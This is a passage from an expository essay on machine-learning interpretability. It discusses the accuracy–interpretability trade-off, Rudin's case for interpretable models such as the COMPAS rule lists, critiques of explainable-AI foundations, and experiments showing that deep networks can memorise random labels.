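The interpretable model is more accurate with 500 records, even though a better model exists, but less accurate with 50,000. These figures are invented, but their pattern follows a standard result that Dziugaite and colleagues use, which sets an upper limit on the estimation error. The limit falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, so a hundred times as many records make it ten times lower. It is higher for more flexible sets of models, which can fit more of the possible ways of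 labelling a set of cases. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that the studies that found a trade-off don't contradict those that found none.

A small data set gives interpretable models a chance to outperform more flexible ones, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) points out that a very flexible model can avoid fitting noise if its built-in tendencies suit the data.

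Even when a perfectly accurate interpretable model exists, it may be hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three alternatives, such as "approve if A and B, or if C and not D, or if E and F". No fast method can reliably learn accurate rules of this form from examples, unless a widely doubted conjecture in computer science is true. A computer can quickly learn an equivalent rule written as a list of conditions that must all hold, but that list may be too long to read easily. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are up to 64,000 possible conditions for it.

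A developer can also give up only some interpretability to gain accuracy. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) describes hybrid models, in which an interpretable model decides the easy cases and passes the rest to an opaque one. Passing more cases to the opaque model makes the hybrid more accurate and less interpretable. The bank could use a simple rule to approve everyone with a high income and a network to decide on everyone with a low income. It would be right 80% of the time again, and half of its decisions would be easy to explain. But every refusal would come from the network, and refused applicants are the people who most want a reason.

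### The cost of simplifying an explanation

Post-hoc explanations seem to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and explanation because they leave the opaque model, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the existence of this trade-off contentious. It notes the advantage of post-hoc explanations but warns that some may be less faithful to the model because they describe a stand-in for it.

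Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, shows that an explanation much simpler than the model cannot be completely faithful to it. He treats an explanation as a second function meant to give the same outputs as the model. He measures the simplicity of both by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pattern of outputs. If the explanation's complexity is lower than the model's by more than a small constant, the two must disagree on at least one input.

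The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an explanation simpler than the model agreed with it on every input. The program for the explanation would then also be a program for the model. But the model's complexity is by definition the length of its shortest program, so no shorter program can exist.

A hypothetical lending model takes income and debts as whole numbers from 0 to 99, which gives 10,000 possible applicants. It refuses anyone whose debts exceed their income and approves everyone else, except for three arbitrary combinations, where it does the opposite. "Refuse if debts exceed income" is a simple explanation of this model, but it is wrong for three of the 10,000 possible applicants. Correcting it would require listing the exceptions, at about 13 bits each, which would make the explanation as complex as the model.

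In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make a similar point without the mathematics. An explanation that matched an opaque model completely would be equal to the model, and the model would no longer be opaque. They want researchers to put less effort into post-hoc explanations and more into having experts verify what AI systems produce.

Rao's theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree at least once. It doesn't establish how many disagreements there are or whether they matter. For most purposes, an explanation that is right for 9,997 applicants out of 10,000 would be excellent. Rao also argues that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. The theorem alone cannot establish that, because three errors in 10,000 may well be negligible.

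A large network is not necessarily complex in Rao's sense either. A network with a billion weights could do nothing except check whether debts exceed income, and one sentence would explain it perfectly. There is no general method for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers usually can't tell how much of a network's size is needed for what it does. A short program also isn't always easy to understand. A bank could number its applicants and approve each one whose number matches the position of an even digit in π. The program would be very short, but no applicant would accept the rule as a reason for the decision.

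Rao's result about smooth functions gives a better sense of why large models are hard to explain. If a model's output changes only gradually as its inputs change, one can always approximate it by dividing the range of inputs into a grid and listing one output per cell. Suppose every input runs from 0 to 1, the output changes no faster than the inputs do, and an error of 0.05 is acceptable. Rao's method then needs 225 cells for two inputs, but about a million billion for ten, though many models have far shorter descriptions. He also notes that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be right for a limited range of inputs. In the toy loan network, one short formula is exact for the approved applicant and others like her, but wrong for the refused one.

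Rao's theorem is about how well an explanation matches a model, not about the model's accuracy. If the three exceptions in the lending model came from errors in its training data, the simple rule would be an unfaithful explanation of the model but a better way to decide who gets a loan.

### From the trade-off to trust

The argument from accuracy needs a premise from the argument from interpretability to reach a conclusion about trust. The premise is that people are justified in trusting a model only as far as they can follow its reasoning. On hard tasks, the most accurate models are too complex to follow. Any explanation simple enough to follow will get some part of such a model wrong, and users may not know which part. It follows that people have the least reason to trust the most useful models.

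This has some support as a description of how people behave. Mumuni and Mumuni say that opacity makes people reluctant to adopt machine learning in fields such as healthcare, and Dziugaite and colleagues mention medical work in which people rejected opaque models that outperformed interpretable ones. Biostatisticians told Breiman that doctors could interpret logistic regression, and he expected doctors to choose it over a more accurate forest. He thought they would be asking the wrong question, because they needed accurate information about the disease.

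A model that is harder to explain isn't necessarily harder to trust, because accuracy is itself a reason to trust a model. *Disciplining Deliberation* observes that people don't usually want interpretability for its own sake. If a hospital wants a readable model so that its doctors can catch mistakes, then interpretability and accuracy serve the same purpose, and the hospital should choose whichever model leads to fewer mistakes. But a refused loan applicant who wants to challenge the decision needs a reason she can dispute, and a more accurate model doesn't give her one.

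The way people measure the accuracy they would give up is also flawed, because they usually compare models on test data that resemble the training data, where shortcuts count as accuracy. Part of the X-ray network's score of 0.931 came from recognising the hospital. A hospital that instead chose a readable model with a score of 0.85 would seem to give up a lot of accuracy, but it might lose none on its own patients. The loss is real when the test cases resemble the patients the hospital will treat and using the model won't change the care that produced the data. In that case, doctors who insist on a readable model are accepting extra errors, and they need a better reason than general unease about black boxes.

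## The argument that interpretable models can match deep networks

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that interpretable models often make no more errors than opaque ones. Where that is true, doctors who insist on a model they can understand don't need a special reason. Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University who has worked on models for healthcare, criminal justice and the power grid. For high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment, she wants people to use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards.

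### The case for replacing opaque models

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, which means tables whose columns stand for things people recognise, like age or missed payments. She writes that neural networks and random forests often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of rules, provided the data is well prepared.

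Rudin also objects to the way people look for a trade-off. DARPA's chart seems to be based on running several methods on one fixed data set and comparing the scores. In practice, analysts study their results, find mistakes in the data and try again, which is easier with a model they can read. Rudin learned this while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from messy records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the logistic regression models and comment on them, which helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions significantly.

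Rudin also objects that post-hoc explanations are unreliable. Suppose a bank explains its network with a simple stand-in model that agrees with the network 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 applicants, 100 will get an explanation that is wrong about the network. An applicant cannot tell whether she is one of the 100, so in Rudin's view she cannot trust the explanation, and therefore cannot trust the network either.

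That conclusion needs qualifying, because the bank has both models' outputs and can withhold the explanation from the 100 applicants they disagree about. The other 900 are a harder problem, since two models can give the same output for different reasons.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores. Race mattered in that model even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so race could have made up for any nonlinear effects that ProPublica's model missed, even if COMPAS never used race.

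Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, but it does not show how the network uses them. Rudin prints two such maps for a photograph of a husky, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same.

An interpretable model avoids these problems because it needs no stand-in.

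### Why an accurate simple model might exist

It would be convenient if simple models were as accurate as complicated ones, but that is no reason to expect it. Rudin gives a technical reason, which she calls the Rashomon set argument. Breiman had used the name "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events, for the fact that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all of those models:

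Rashomon set = every model f in the class with loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + ε

The loss is the model's error on the data, often with a penalty for complexity, and ε is a small tolerance. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as typical. If we ignore the penalty and the best model is wrong 30% of the time, a tolerance of two percentage points admits every model that is wrong at most 32% of the time.

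The argument depends on the set being large, and noise helps make it large. Noise here means that the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. For example, of two defendants with identical records, one may be arrested again and the other not.

Suppose one model captures the real pattern perfectly, and a second model disagrees with it on 10% of cases. Without noise, the second model's error rate is ten percentage points higher. If chance reverses 40% of all outcomes, the first model is right on 60% of the disputed cases and the second on 40%. This 20-point difference applies to only a tenth of all cases, so the overall gap shrinks to two points. A set of all models within two points of the best would then include the second model, which it would have excluded without noise.

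*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin's reply to Breiman, argues that noise also makes a model's results vary more between samples, so complicated models do worse on new data. Analysts respond by searching among simpler models, and a larger share of the models in a simpler class tends to perform well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) supports this last claim with a derivation that relies on some assumptions about decision trees, and with measurements of trees and linear models on 19 data sets.

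The remaining step is to explain why a large set of accurate models would contain a simple one. Suppose the most accurate model plots the risk of arrest against age as a wavy line, and any line close to it is about as accurate. If the waves are small, a smooth curve that falls and then levels off will be close enough to be about as accurate too. The same reasoning applies to more complicated functions, as long as simpler ones can approximate them well.

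A large set of accurate models is likely to include a simple one, but this is not guaranteed. The set could contain a million nearly identical networks and no short rule list. So Rudin asks that the set be large and that its models make diverse predictions.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) found in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that when the set is large, most machine learning methods perform about equally well and simple, accurate models exist. Because measuring the whole set is usually impractical, they suggest running several standard methods first as a rough test. If the scores are close, the harder search for an interpretable model is probably worth the effort.

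Breiman's results fit this account. Random forests beat single trees by a wide margin at recognizing handwritten digits, where the image nearly always determines the digit, but only slightly at predicting diabetes, where a few measurements leave the diagnosis much less certain.

According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Breiman saw a general conflict between simplicity and accuracy partly because he tested weak examples of simple models. His trees came from CART, a 1984 method that chooses one question at a time and never checks whether a different first question would have led to a better tree. Computers can now optimise a small tree as a whole within minutes. His other simple model, logistic regression, normally gives every extra year of age the same effect, although the risk of another arrest falls with age and then flattens out. An additive model like the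 one for pneumonia can follow that curve and still fit on a sheet of paper.

### Hoadley's scorecard

Bruce Hoadley, a statistician at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, described something similar in a comment published with Breiman's 2001 paper. The company used scorecards, which add up the points a customer gets for characteristics such as the number of late payments. Hoadley had 36 characteristics to choose from. To his surprise, every model he fitted with between 27 and 36 of them did equally well on the test data, so he kept the one with 27.

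He then tried to improve this scorecard with adjustments for particular groups of customers, since he assumed that the characteristics must interact, but none of them helped. A colleague had earlier trained a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data, and the scorecard, which had 162, slightly outperformed it.

Breiman called the company's method an exception and wrote that interpretability was "a secondary goal that can be finessed". His example was a money management firm that picked stocks with large neural networks. To satisfy its clients, the firm showed them decision trees fitted to the networks' outputs, which is the kind of explanation Rudin distrusts.

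Rudin thinks Hoadley's result is the norm for noisy data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* she mentions a 2018 competition run by the same company, by then called FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted just as well, and one won a prize.

Hoadley made a weaker claim, writing that he could not promise the same result on every data set. His scorecard was also unusually large. He called it the "Fat Scorecard", and a typical one had about 15 characteristics. It beat a thinner, more traditional scorecard on the original test data and on data from one, two and three years later. In his case the simpler model did perform worse, but he could avoid that loss by using a longer scorecard instead of a neural network.

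### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether courts need an opaque score to predict new offences. Their program, CORELS, looks for the rule list that minimises this sum:

share of training cases wrong + λ × number of rules

They set λ at 0.005, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people out of 6,200. The program works out the best score that any list with a given beginning could reach. If that is worse than the best score found so far, it drops every list with that beginning, so it doesn't have to try them all. When nothing remains to check, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower total. The search took about a minute.

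Rudin reprints one of the resulting lists, which predicts whether somebody will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is 18–20 and male, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A 19-year-old man with no prior offences meets the first rule, so the model predicts that he will be arrested. A 35-year-old woman with three prior offences meets none of the first three rules, because the third requires more than three offences, so the model predicts no arrest. The man's lawyer can see without an expert's help that a woman of the same age with the same clean record would have got the opposite prediction, and could object on that basis.

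Angelino and colleagues used the records of 6,907 people who had received COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They split the records into ten parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The lists they tested had slightly different age bands from the printed one.

| | Rule lists | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Standard deviation across the ten tests | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
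| Information needed | Age, sex, prior offences | More than 130 answers |

The difference in accuracy is much smaller than the variation between tests, so the two are effectively tied. An even shorter list that used only age and prior offences did about as well. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire is also a weakness. Rudin points out that if staff enter 1% of the answers wrongly, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake. With 130 answers and independent errors, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

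This is good evidence against paying for a secret score, but it is less relevant to deep networks. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin believes it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Angelino and colleagues also compared their lists with random forests and several other methods and found no significant differences, but they did not include a neural network.

An accuracy of 66% also means that about one prediction in three is wrong, and being able to read the rules makes them neither more accurate nor fair. The rule lists and COMPAS both wrongly predicted new offences more often for black defendants than for white ones. But the short lists do show a likely cause. They use age and prior offences, and the black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4 against 2.6 for white defendants. People can still disagree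 about whether a court should count these factors, but they can see that the rules use them.

### Images and language

The argument is much weaker when the data has no meaningful columns, as with images. A rule such as "if pixel 4,071 is dark, predict pneumonia" is short, but it would be useless to a radiologist and almost certainly inaccurate. Rudin and Carlson (2019) say in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that almost all methods perform similarly in many fields, but acknowledge that deep learning leads in computer vision.

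*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* attributes the dominance of very complex networks on images to a lack of noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so chance doesn't hide the differences between good and mediocre models. Rudin puts language in the same category and accepts that very complex networks dominate there too.

Noise alone is not enough for the Rashomon argument, which also needs simple models that can approximate the complicated ones. For raw images, such models often don't exist. For example, whether a patient will die within five years is uncertain even with a perfect chest scan, so many networks might predict it about equally well. A short rule about pixels may still do worse, because simple functions of pixels may not come close to any of those networks.

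For images, Rudin proposes a different kind of interpretable model, a prototype network. During training, it picks out parts of the images as typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the bird resemble these prototypes and uses a weighted sum of the similarities to identify the species. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

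The prototypes are part of the calculation, which is an advantage over a saliency map. But the network learns what counts as similar through many layers that nobody can interpret. A person can see that it matched one bird's head to another's and may still not know whether it matched the shape, the colour or the blurred background.

There is more agreement that the argument does not yet apply to language models. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but write that large language models "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations". Rudin, a co-author, has not given up her view about bail or credit, but she and her colleagues accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for such models.

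A newer system challenges this in part. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. They first labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, which could be as specific as "state elections". The last stage of the model then has to build its output from concepts, so that the score of each possible word is a sum:

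score of a word = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + remainder

A user can see which concepts raised a word's score and can strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output. The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score, whereas a post-hoc explanation estimates them.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, against 60.0 for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, two ordinary models of similar size. These scores don't isolate the effect of the concepts on accuracy, because the ordinary models were trained with several times as much computing power. In more controlled experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the concept stage, and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale.

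Steerling-8B may still be hard for people to follow. Each score draws on up to 32 concepts from the labelled library and up to 128 that the model forms itself, without labels from people. The layers that determine which concepts are active are those of an ordinary large network, so a user could learn that "state elections" made a word more likely without learning why that concept was active. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. The model is also not interpretable by the definition of Moshkovitz and colleagues, which requires explicit logic on a human scale.

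### When a readable model gets too long

A model made entirely of readable parts can still be hard to understand if it is large. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Hoadley applied a looser standard in his comment on Breiman, where he called his company's larger products "very interpretable". His simplified example of such a system had about 100 characteristics, each divided into ten ranges, for ten groups of customers. That makes 10,000 features, five times the number of weights in the neural network that his scorecard beat.

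Rudin answers that a decision from a long model can still have a short explanation. A bank could refuse a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". A refused applicant needs to see only one condition that applies to her, because it would be a true and sufficient reason for the refusal.

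This works well for explaining refusals, which is what Rudin designed it for. It works less well for an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan, because she may fix the condition she was shown and then fail another. It does little for a regulator, who has to check hundreds of conditions and how they overlap, and may find a long rule list no easier to assess than a small network.

### Who should have to look for a simple model

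Nobody can be sure in advance that a good interpretable model exists for a given task, and finding one can take expert knowledge and a difficult search. Companies that charge for predictions have little reason to pay for that search, since few customers would buy a score they could calculate themselves from three published rules. Rudin therefore considers a law forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She admits that applying it too broadly could discourage companies from developing useful systems.

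She also offers a weaker version, which would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. No one would have to give up a better model. A hospital with a much more accurate scan-reading network could publish the comparison and keep the network. A court considering COMPAS would have to explain why it wanted 130 questions when three would be enough.

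## The argument that explainable AI and deep learning lack a theory

People who want to know why a large language model gave an answer usually have to rely on post-hoc explanations. Critics argue that explainable AI lacks a theory, so people have no good way to tell whether those explanations are right. A related complaint is that nobody can fully explain why deep networks work.

The two complaints are about different missing theories. A theory of explanation would define what an explanation of a model is, when it is correct and who it is good for. A theory of deep learning would explain why trained networks do well on cases they have never seen and predict when they will fail. Researchers could have either one without the other. A complete theory of training might not help a bank explain its decision to an applicant it refused. Researchers might also find a reliable test for explanations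 and still not know why networks learn so well.

### Methods before definitions

Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers in explainable AI work without definitions. They collected 617 papers published at three leading machine learning conferences between 2023 and 2025, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. In 77% of the papers, the main contribution was a new method. Only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, and only 11% included a study with human users, while 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful.

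These figures are rough. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. That 12% error rate is as large as the 11% figures, but far too small to explain the gap between 11% and 77%. By the same count, half of the papers were mainly about models that are interpretable by construction and only a quarter mainly about post-hoc explanations, so the shortage of definitions is a problem for interpretability research in general.

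They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, about 70% of them academics. Twenty wanted their explanations to enhance trust, but 15 (44.1%) did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and five of those eight assumed they were because the explanations matched their expectations. That is a poor reason, since people are least likely to catch a wrong explanation when it confirms what they expect. Eighteen chose a method for its ease of use and 16 for its popularity, while ten wanted one backed by rigorous research.

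Even so, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer. They also note that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood.

Critics argue that the field has invented methods before deciding what the methods are for. As a result, researchers still dispute basic definitions. One long dispute is about whether a language model's output can be explained by its attention, the scores that determine how much the model draws on each word when processing another. Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Many methods also have settings whose meaning nobody has defined. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to an opaque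 model's behaviour on inputs near the one in question. Its users have to choose how close an input must be to count as near, and different choices can give different explanations.

Even a faithful explanation can contain too little information to be useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, she learns nothing from the map about the diagnosis or what to do next.

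They give counterfactual explanations as an example of a well-defined goal. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would have altered the output. The toy loan network refused an applicant with an income of $30,000 and debts of $40,000. It would have approved her at the same income if her debts had been below $28,000. Anyone who can run the network can confirm this. The explanation may still be no use to her if she cannot pay off $12,000, and nobody could act on a counterfactual that required them to be younger.

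### Does practice need to wait for theory?

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put more work into foundations while continuing to develop methods. One of the three objections they discuss is that many existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on, so it would be better to drop them and look for others. They reply that foundations should include goals and tests for future methods, and need not be theorems about existing ones.

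Another objection is that quick experiments help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. Those who call for a theory reply that a lasting framework would save effort otherwise wasted on dead ends. They may be right, but this is a prediction about how research will go, and someone who has to fix a faulty model today could reasonably be unpersuaded.

The most serious objection is that explainable AI might develop as deep learning did, with engineers finding methods that work long before anyone can explain them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anybody could see whether a new network made fewer errors. Explainable AI has no such signal, so trial and error may only add to the confusion.

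That is a good reply, but it makes the lack of measurement seem more urgent than the lack of theory. Researchers could measure an explanation's usefulness by testing whether people do a particular job better with it than without it, as DARPA's programme did with thousands of participants. If such tests became routine, the field might improve by trial and error even while philosophers continued to argue about what an explanation is. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend such tests themselves, and they also list as an open question whether explanations are necessary for validating a model.

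### What would make an explanation correct

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal condition that an explanation has to meet. Its example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model has to allow for age when it judges whether a patient's pressure is high.

Suppose that normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and that the risk of disease depends only on how far a patient is above normal. The best model is then:

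risk score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

Two patients each have a blood pressure of 140. The 40-year-old scores 20 and the 80-year-old scores 0. If we multiply each input by its weight, as in the toy loan network, the older patient gets +140 for blood pressure and −40 for age. A doctor seeing these numbers might conclude that old age protects people from the disease, but the disease is equally common at every age. The model subtracts half the patient's age only to cancel out the normal rise in blood pressure with age.

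Statisticians call an input like age a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the outcome but improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes cases where the suppressor gets more than twice the weight of the input that carries the information.

Haufe and colleagues require that any input a method marks as important be statistically related to the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already proposed this as the minimum people assume when told a feature is important. Many popular feature attribution methods do not meet this condition. Common tests of faithfulness would not reveal the problem, because they remove an input and check whether the model gets worse, as the blood pressure model would without age.

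*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice. The condition is also debatable. The model does use age, so an explanation that gives age a score of −40 is correct about the model and misleading only about the disease.

Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different kinds of correctness. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know whether the model uses age. A regulator who finds that a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex needs to know why, which is harder to determine. The model might be favouring men, or it might be using sex to correct for a difference between men and women in some other measurement, which would make its decisions less dependent on sex. The regulator cannot distinguish these cases from any attribution score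 without information about how the data came about.

Haufe and colleagues therefore want researchers to begin by asking users what they need to know, and then to turn each need into a formal problem. Researchers would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on artificial data for which they know the right explanation. Improvements such as making explanations more stable would come last. The weak point is turning a need into a formal problem, because no proof can establish that the formal version captures what the user wanted. Haufe and colleagues would leave that to agreement among experts from several fields.

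Their argument also applies to interpretable models. Anybody can read the blood pressure formula, and it is certainly faithful because it is the model. But a doctor cannot learn from it whether age causes the disease, results from something that does, or merely corrects another input.

### Explanation as causal knowledge

The doctor lacks knowledge of causes. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) argues that explainable AI has been missing the same thing. Karimi thinks there is a correct answer to compare explanations with, namely the true causal model of whatever people are asking about, whereas many researchers blame the field's disagreements on the absence of such an answer. A causal model is a set of equations that state how each variable depends on its direct causes, together with the probabilities of any outside influences.

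For example, nobody could learn from the pneumonia records what would happen if a hospital sent patients with asthma home. Researchers could predict this with a causal model in which asthma leads to intensive care, and intensive care to survival, by changing the care in the model and recalculating survival.

Karimi sorts requests for explanation into six questions. Two are about the data, such as what factors produced it. Two are about how the model and its internal parts work, and two are about why the model made a particular decision and what would have changed that decision. He then gives two theorems. The first is that someone with the true causal model can answer all six questions completely, provided there are no unmeasured common causes. The second is that someone whose causal model is wrong in any respect will get at least one of the six wrong.

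The second theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because its proof assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. From this it follows almost immediately that a wrong model gives a wrong answer to at least one of them. The theorem also concerns someone who wants perfect answers to all six questions. A refused applicant usually has one question, and she may get a correct answer from a causal model that is wrong about other things.

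The first theorem has a different problem. The true causal model of how a network turns inputs into outputs is already available, because it is the network's own calculation, but people cannot follow it. Karimi recognises this and says researchers need to group a network's small parts into larger concepts that people understand. Choosing those groups is most of the work of explaining a network, and his theorems don't determine which choice is best.

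For questions about the world outside the network, finding the causal model at all is difficult, because several models can fit the same records equally well and a hidden common cause can make two unrelated things look connected. Karimi presents the true model as an ideal to approximate. He grants that explanations based on correlation may be enough for detecting patterns or biases, and that equations may not match the way people reason about objects and forces.

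### Are networks already explainable?

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) denies that a theory of explanation is missing. Philosophers of science have been developing such theories since the 1940s, and the paper argues that four of the best known apply to neural networks as they do to anything else.

In the oldest of these theories, explaining an event means deducing it from facts and at least one general law. For example, a steel ball rolls across a table because magnets attract iron and somebody brought a magnet close. We can explain why the loan applicant was refused in the same way, by deducing her score of −6 from the toy network's formulas and her two inputs. Erasmus and colleagues outline the same kind of explanation for an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density, which is still a deduction even though it has far more steps.

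They conclude that complexity makes a network harder to understand but no harder to explain. On this view, the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability is between accuracy and understanding. They reserve "interpretation" for turning an explanation into a more understandable one, for example by restricting it to a single case or replacing the network with a simpler approximation.

This distinction is useful, but it doesn't solve the practical problem. If a bank sent a refused applicant the several billion multiplications behind its decision, it would have explained the decision in this sense, but that wouldn't help her. She needs a good interpretation, which raises the question of how closely the simpler account must match the original before understanding one counts as understanding the other. Erasmus and colleagues say the two should be related in a special way, such as by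 approximation, but how good an approximation is depends on which differences people choose to measure. Another philosopher, Krishnan, thinks the search for definitions is itself misguided because it encourages people to treat transparency as the only remedy for problems that may have others.

The three proposals are compatible because they answer different questions about the blood pressure model. Erasmus and colleagues would accept the formula and the older patient's numbers, including his age, as an explanation of his score. Haufe and colleagues would object to calling his age important if the doctor wants to learn about the disease. Karimi would ask what she wants to change, since entering a different age would change the score but not the patient's health. So there may never be one theory of explanation, and people may not need one if each method comes with a stated question and a test.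 Most methods don't yet, which is good reason to doubt them, but counterfactual explanations show that it is possible.

### Networks that can memorise anything

Deep learning lacks a different theory, one of why models generalise, meaning that they do well on new cases as well as on their training data. Researchers used to have such a theory, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Few models in an inflexible set will fit a large data set by luck, so one that fits well has probably captured a real pattern. The less flexible the set, the stronger the guarantee.

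Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this reasoning could not explain the success of deep networks. They trained networks on small pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, using the true labels. They then trained the same networks on labels chosen at random, so that a frog might be labelled a truck. Because the random labels had no connection to what the pictures showed, a network could fit them only by memorising them.

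| Network | Weights | Labels | Correct on training pictures | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Inception | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | True | 100% | 52.4% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | Random | 100% | 10.5% |

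The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, but on new pictures they did no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues had not changed the training settings to make memorising easier. On a much larger collection of about a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a network still fitted 95% of the random labels.

The classical guarantee depends on the set of models, and that set was the same in both experiments. With random labels, the gap between Inception's accuracy on the training pictures and on new ones was about 90 percentage points. Any guarantee that covers both experiments must allow for that gap, so it is useless for the network trained on true labels, whose gap was only 14 points.

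One standard measure of flexibility, called Rademacher complexity, makes the problem plain. Suppose there are only two labels, +1 and −1, and we assign them to n pictures by tossing a coin. The measure is then the average, over many rounds of tossing, of:

the highest value any model can reach for (1/n) × sum of (random label × model's output)

A single fixed model would average zero, because it would match about half of the labels and miss the other half. If the network can match every set of labels, each product is 1, so the average is also 1, the highest possible value. The theory then places no useful limit on the errors the network might make on new pictures.

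The techniques engineers use to discourage memorising, such as keeping the weights small, also don't seem to fully explain why networks generalise. When Zhang and colleagues switched off two of them, Inception's accuracy on new pictures fell only from 89% to 86%.

Networks trained on true labels could have merely memorised them, and classical theory doesn't explain why they did something better. A popular answer is that training favours the simplest of the many models that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the old theory seems to support this answer but doesn't prove it. The old theorems connect good performance to the simplicity of a whole set of models, whereas the new accounts concern the simplicity of an individual model, such as having small weights. No theorem connects that kind of simplicity to good performance.

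A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that a network deserves trust, and it does not determine how the network will behave on other data. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels gave substantially different answers on pictures outside the training data.

### A mechanics of learning

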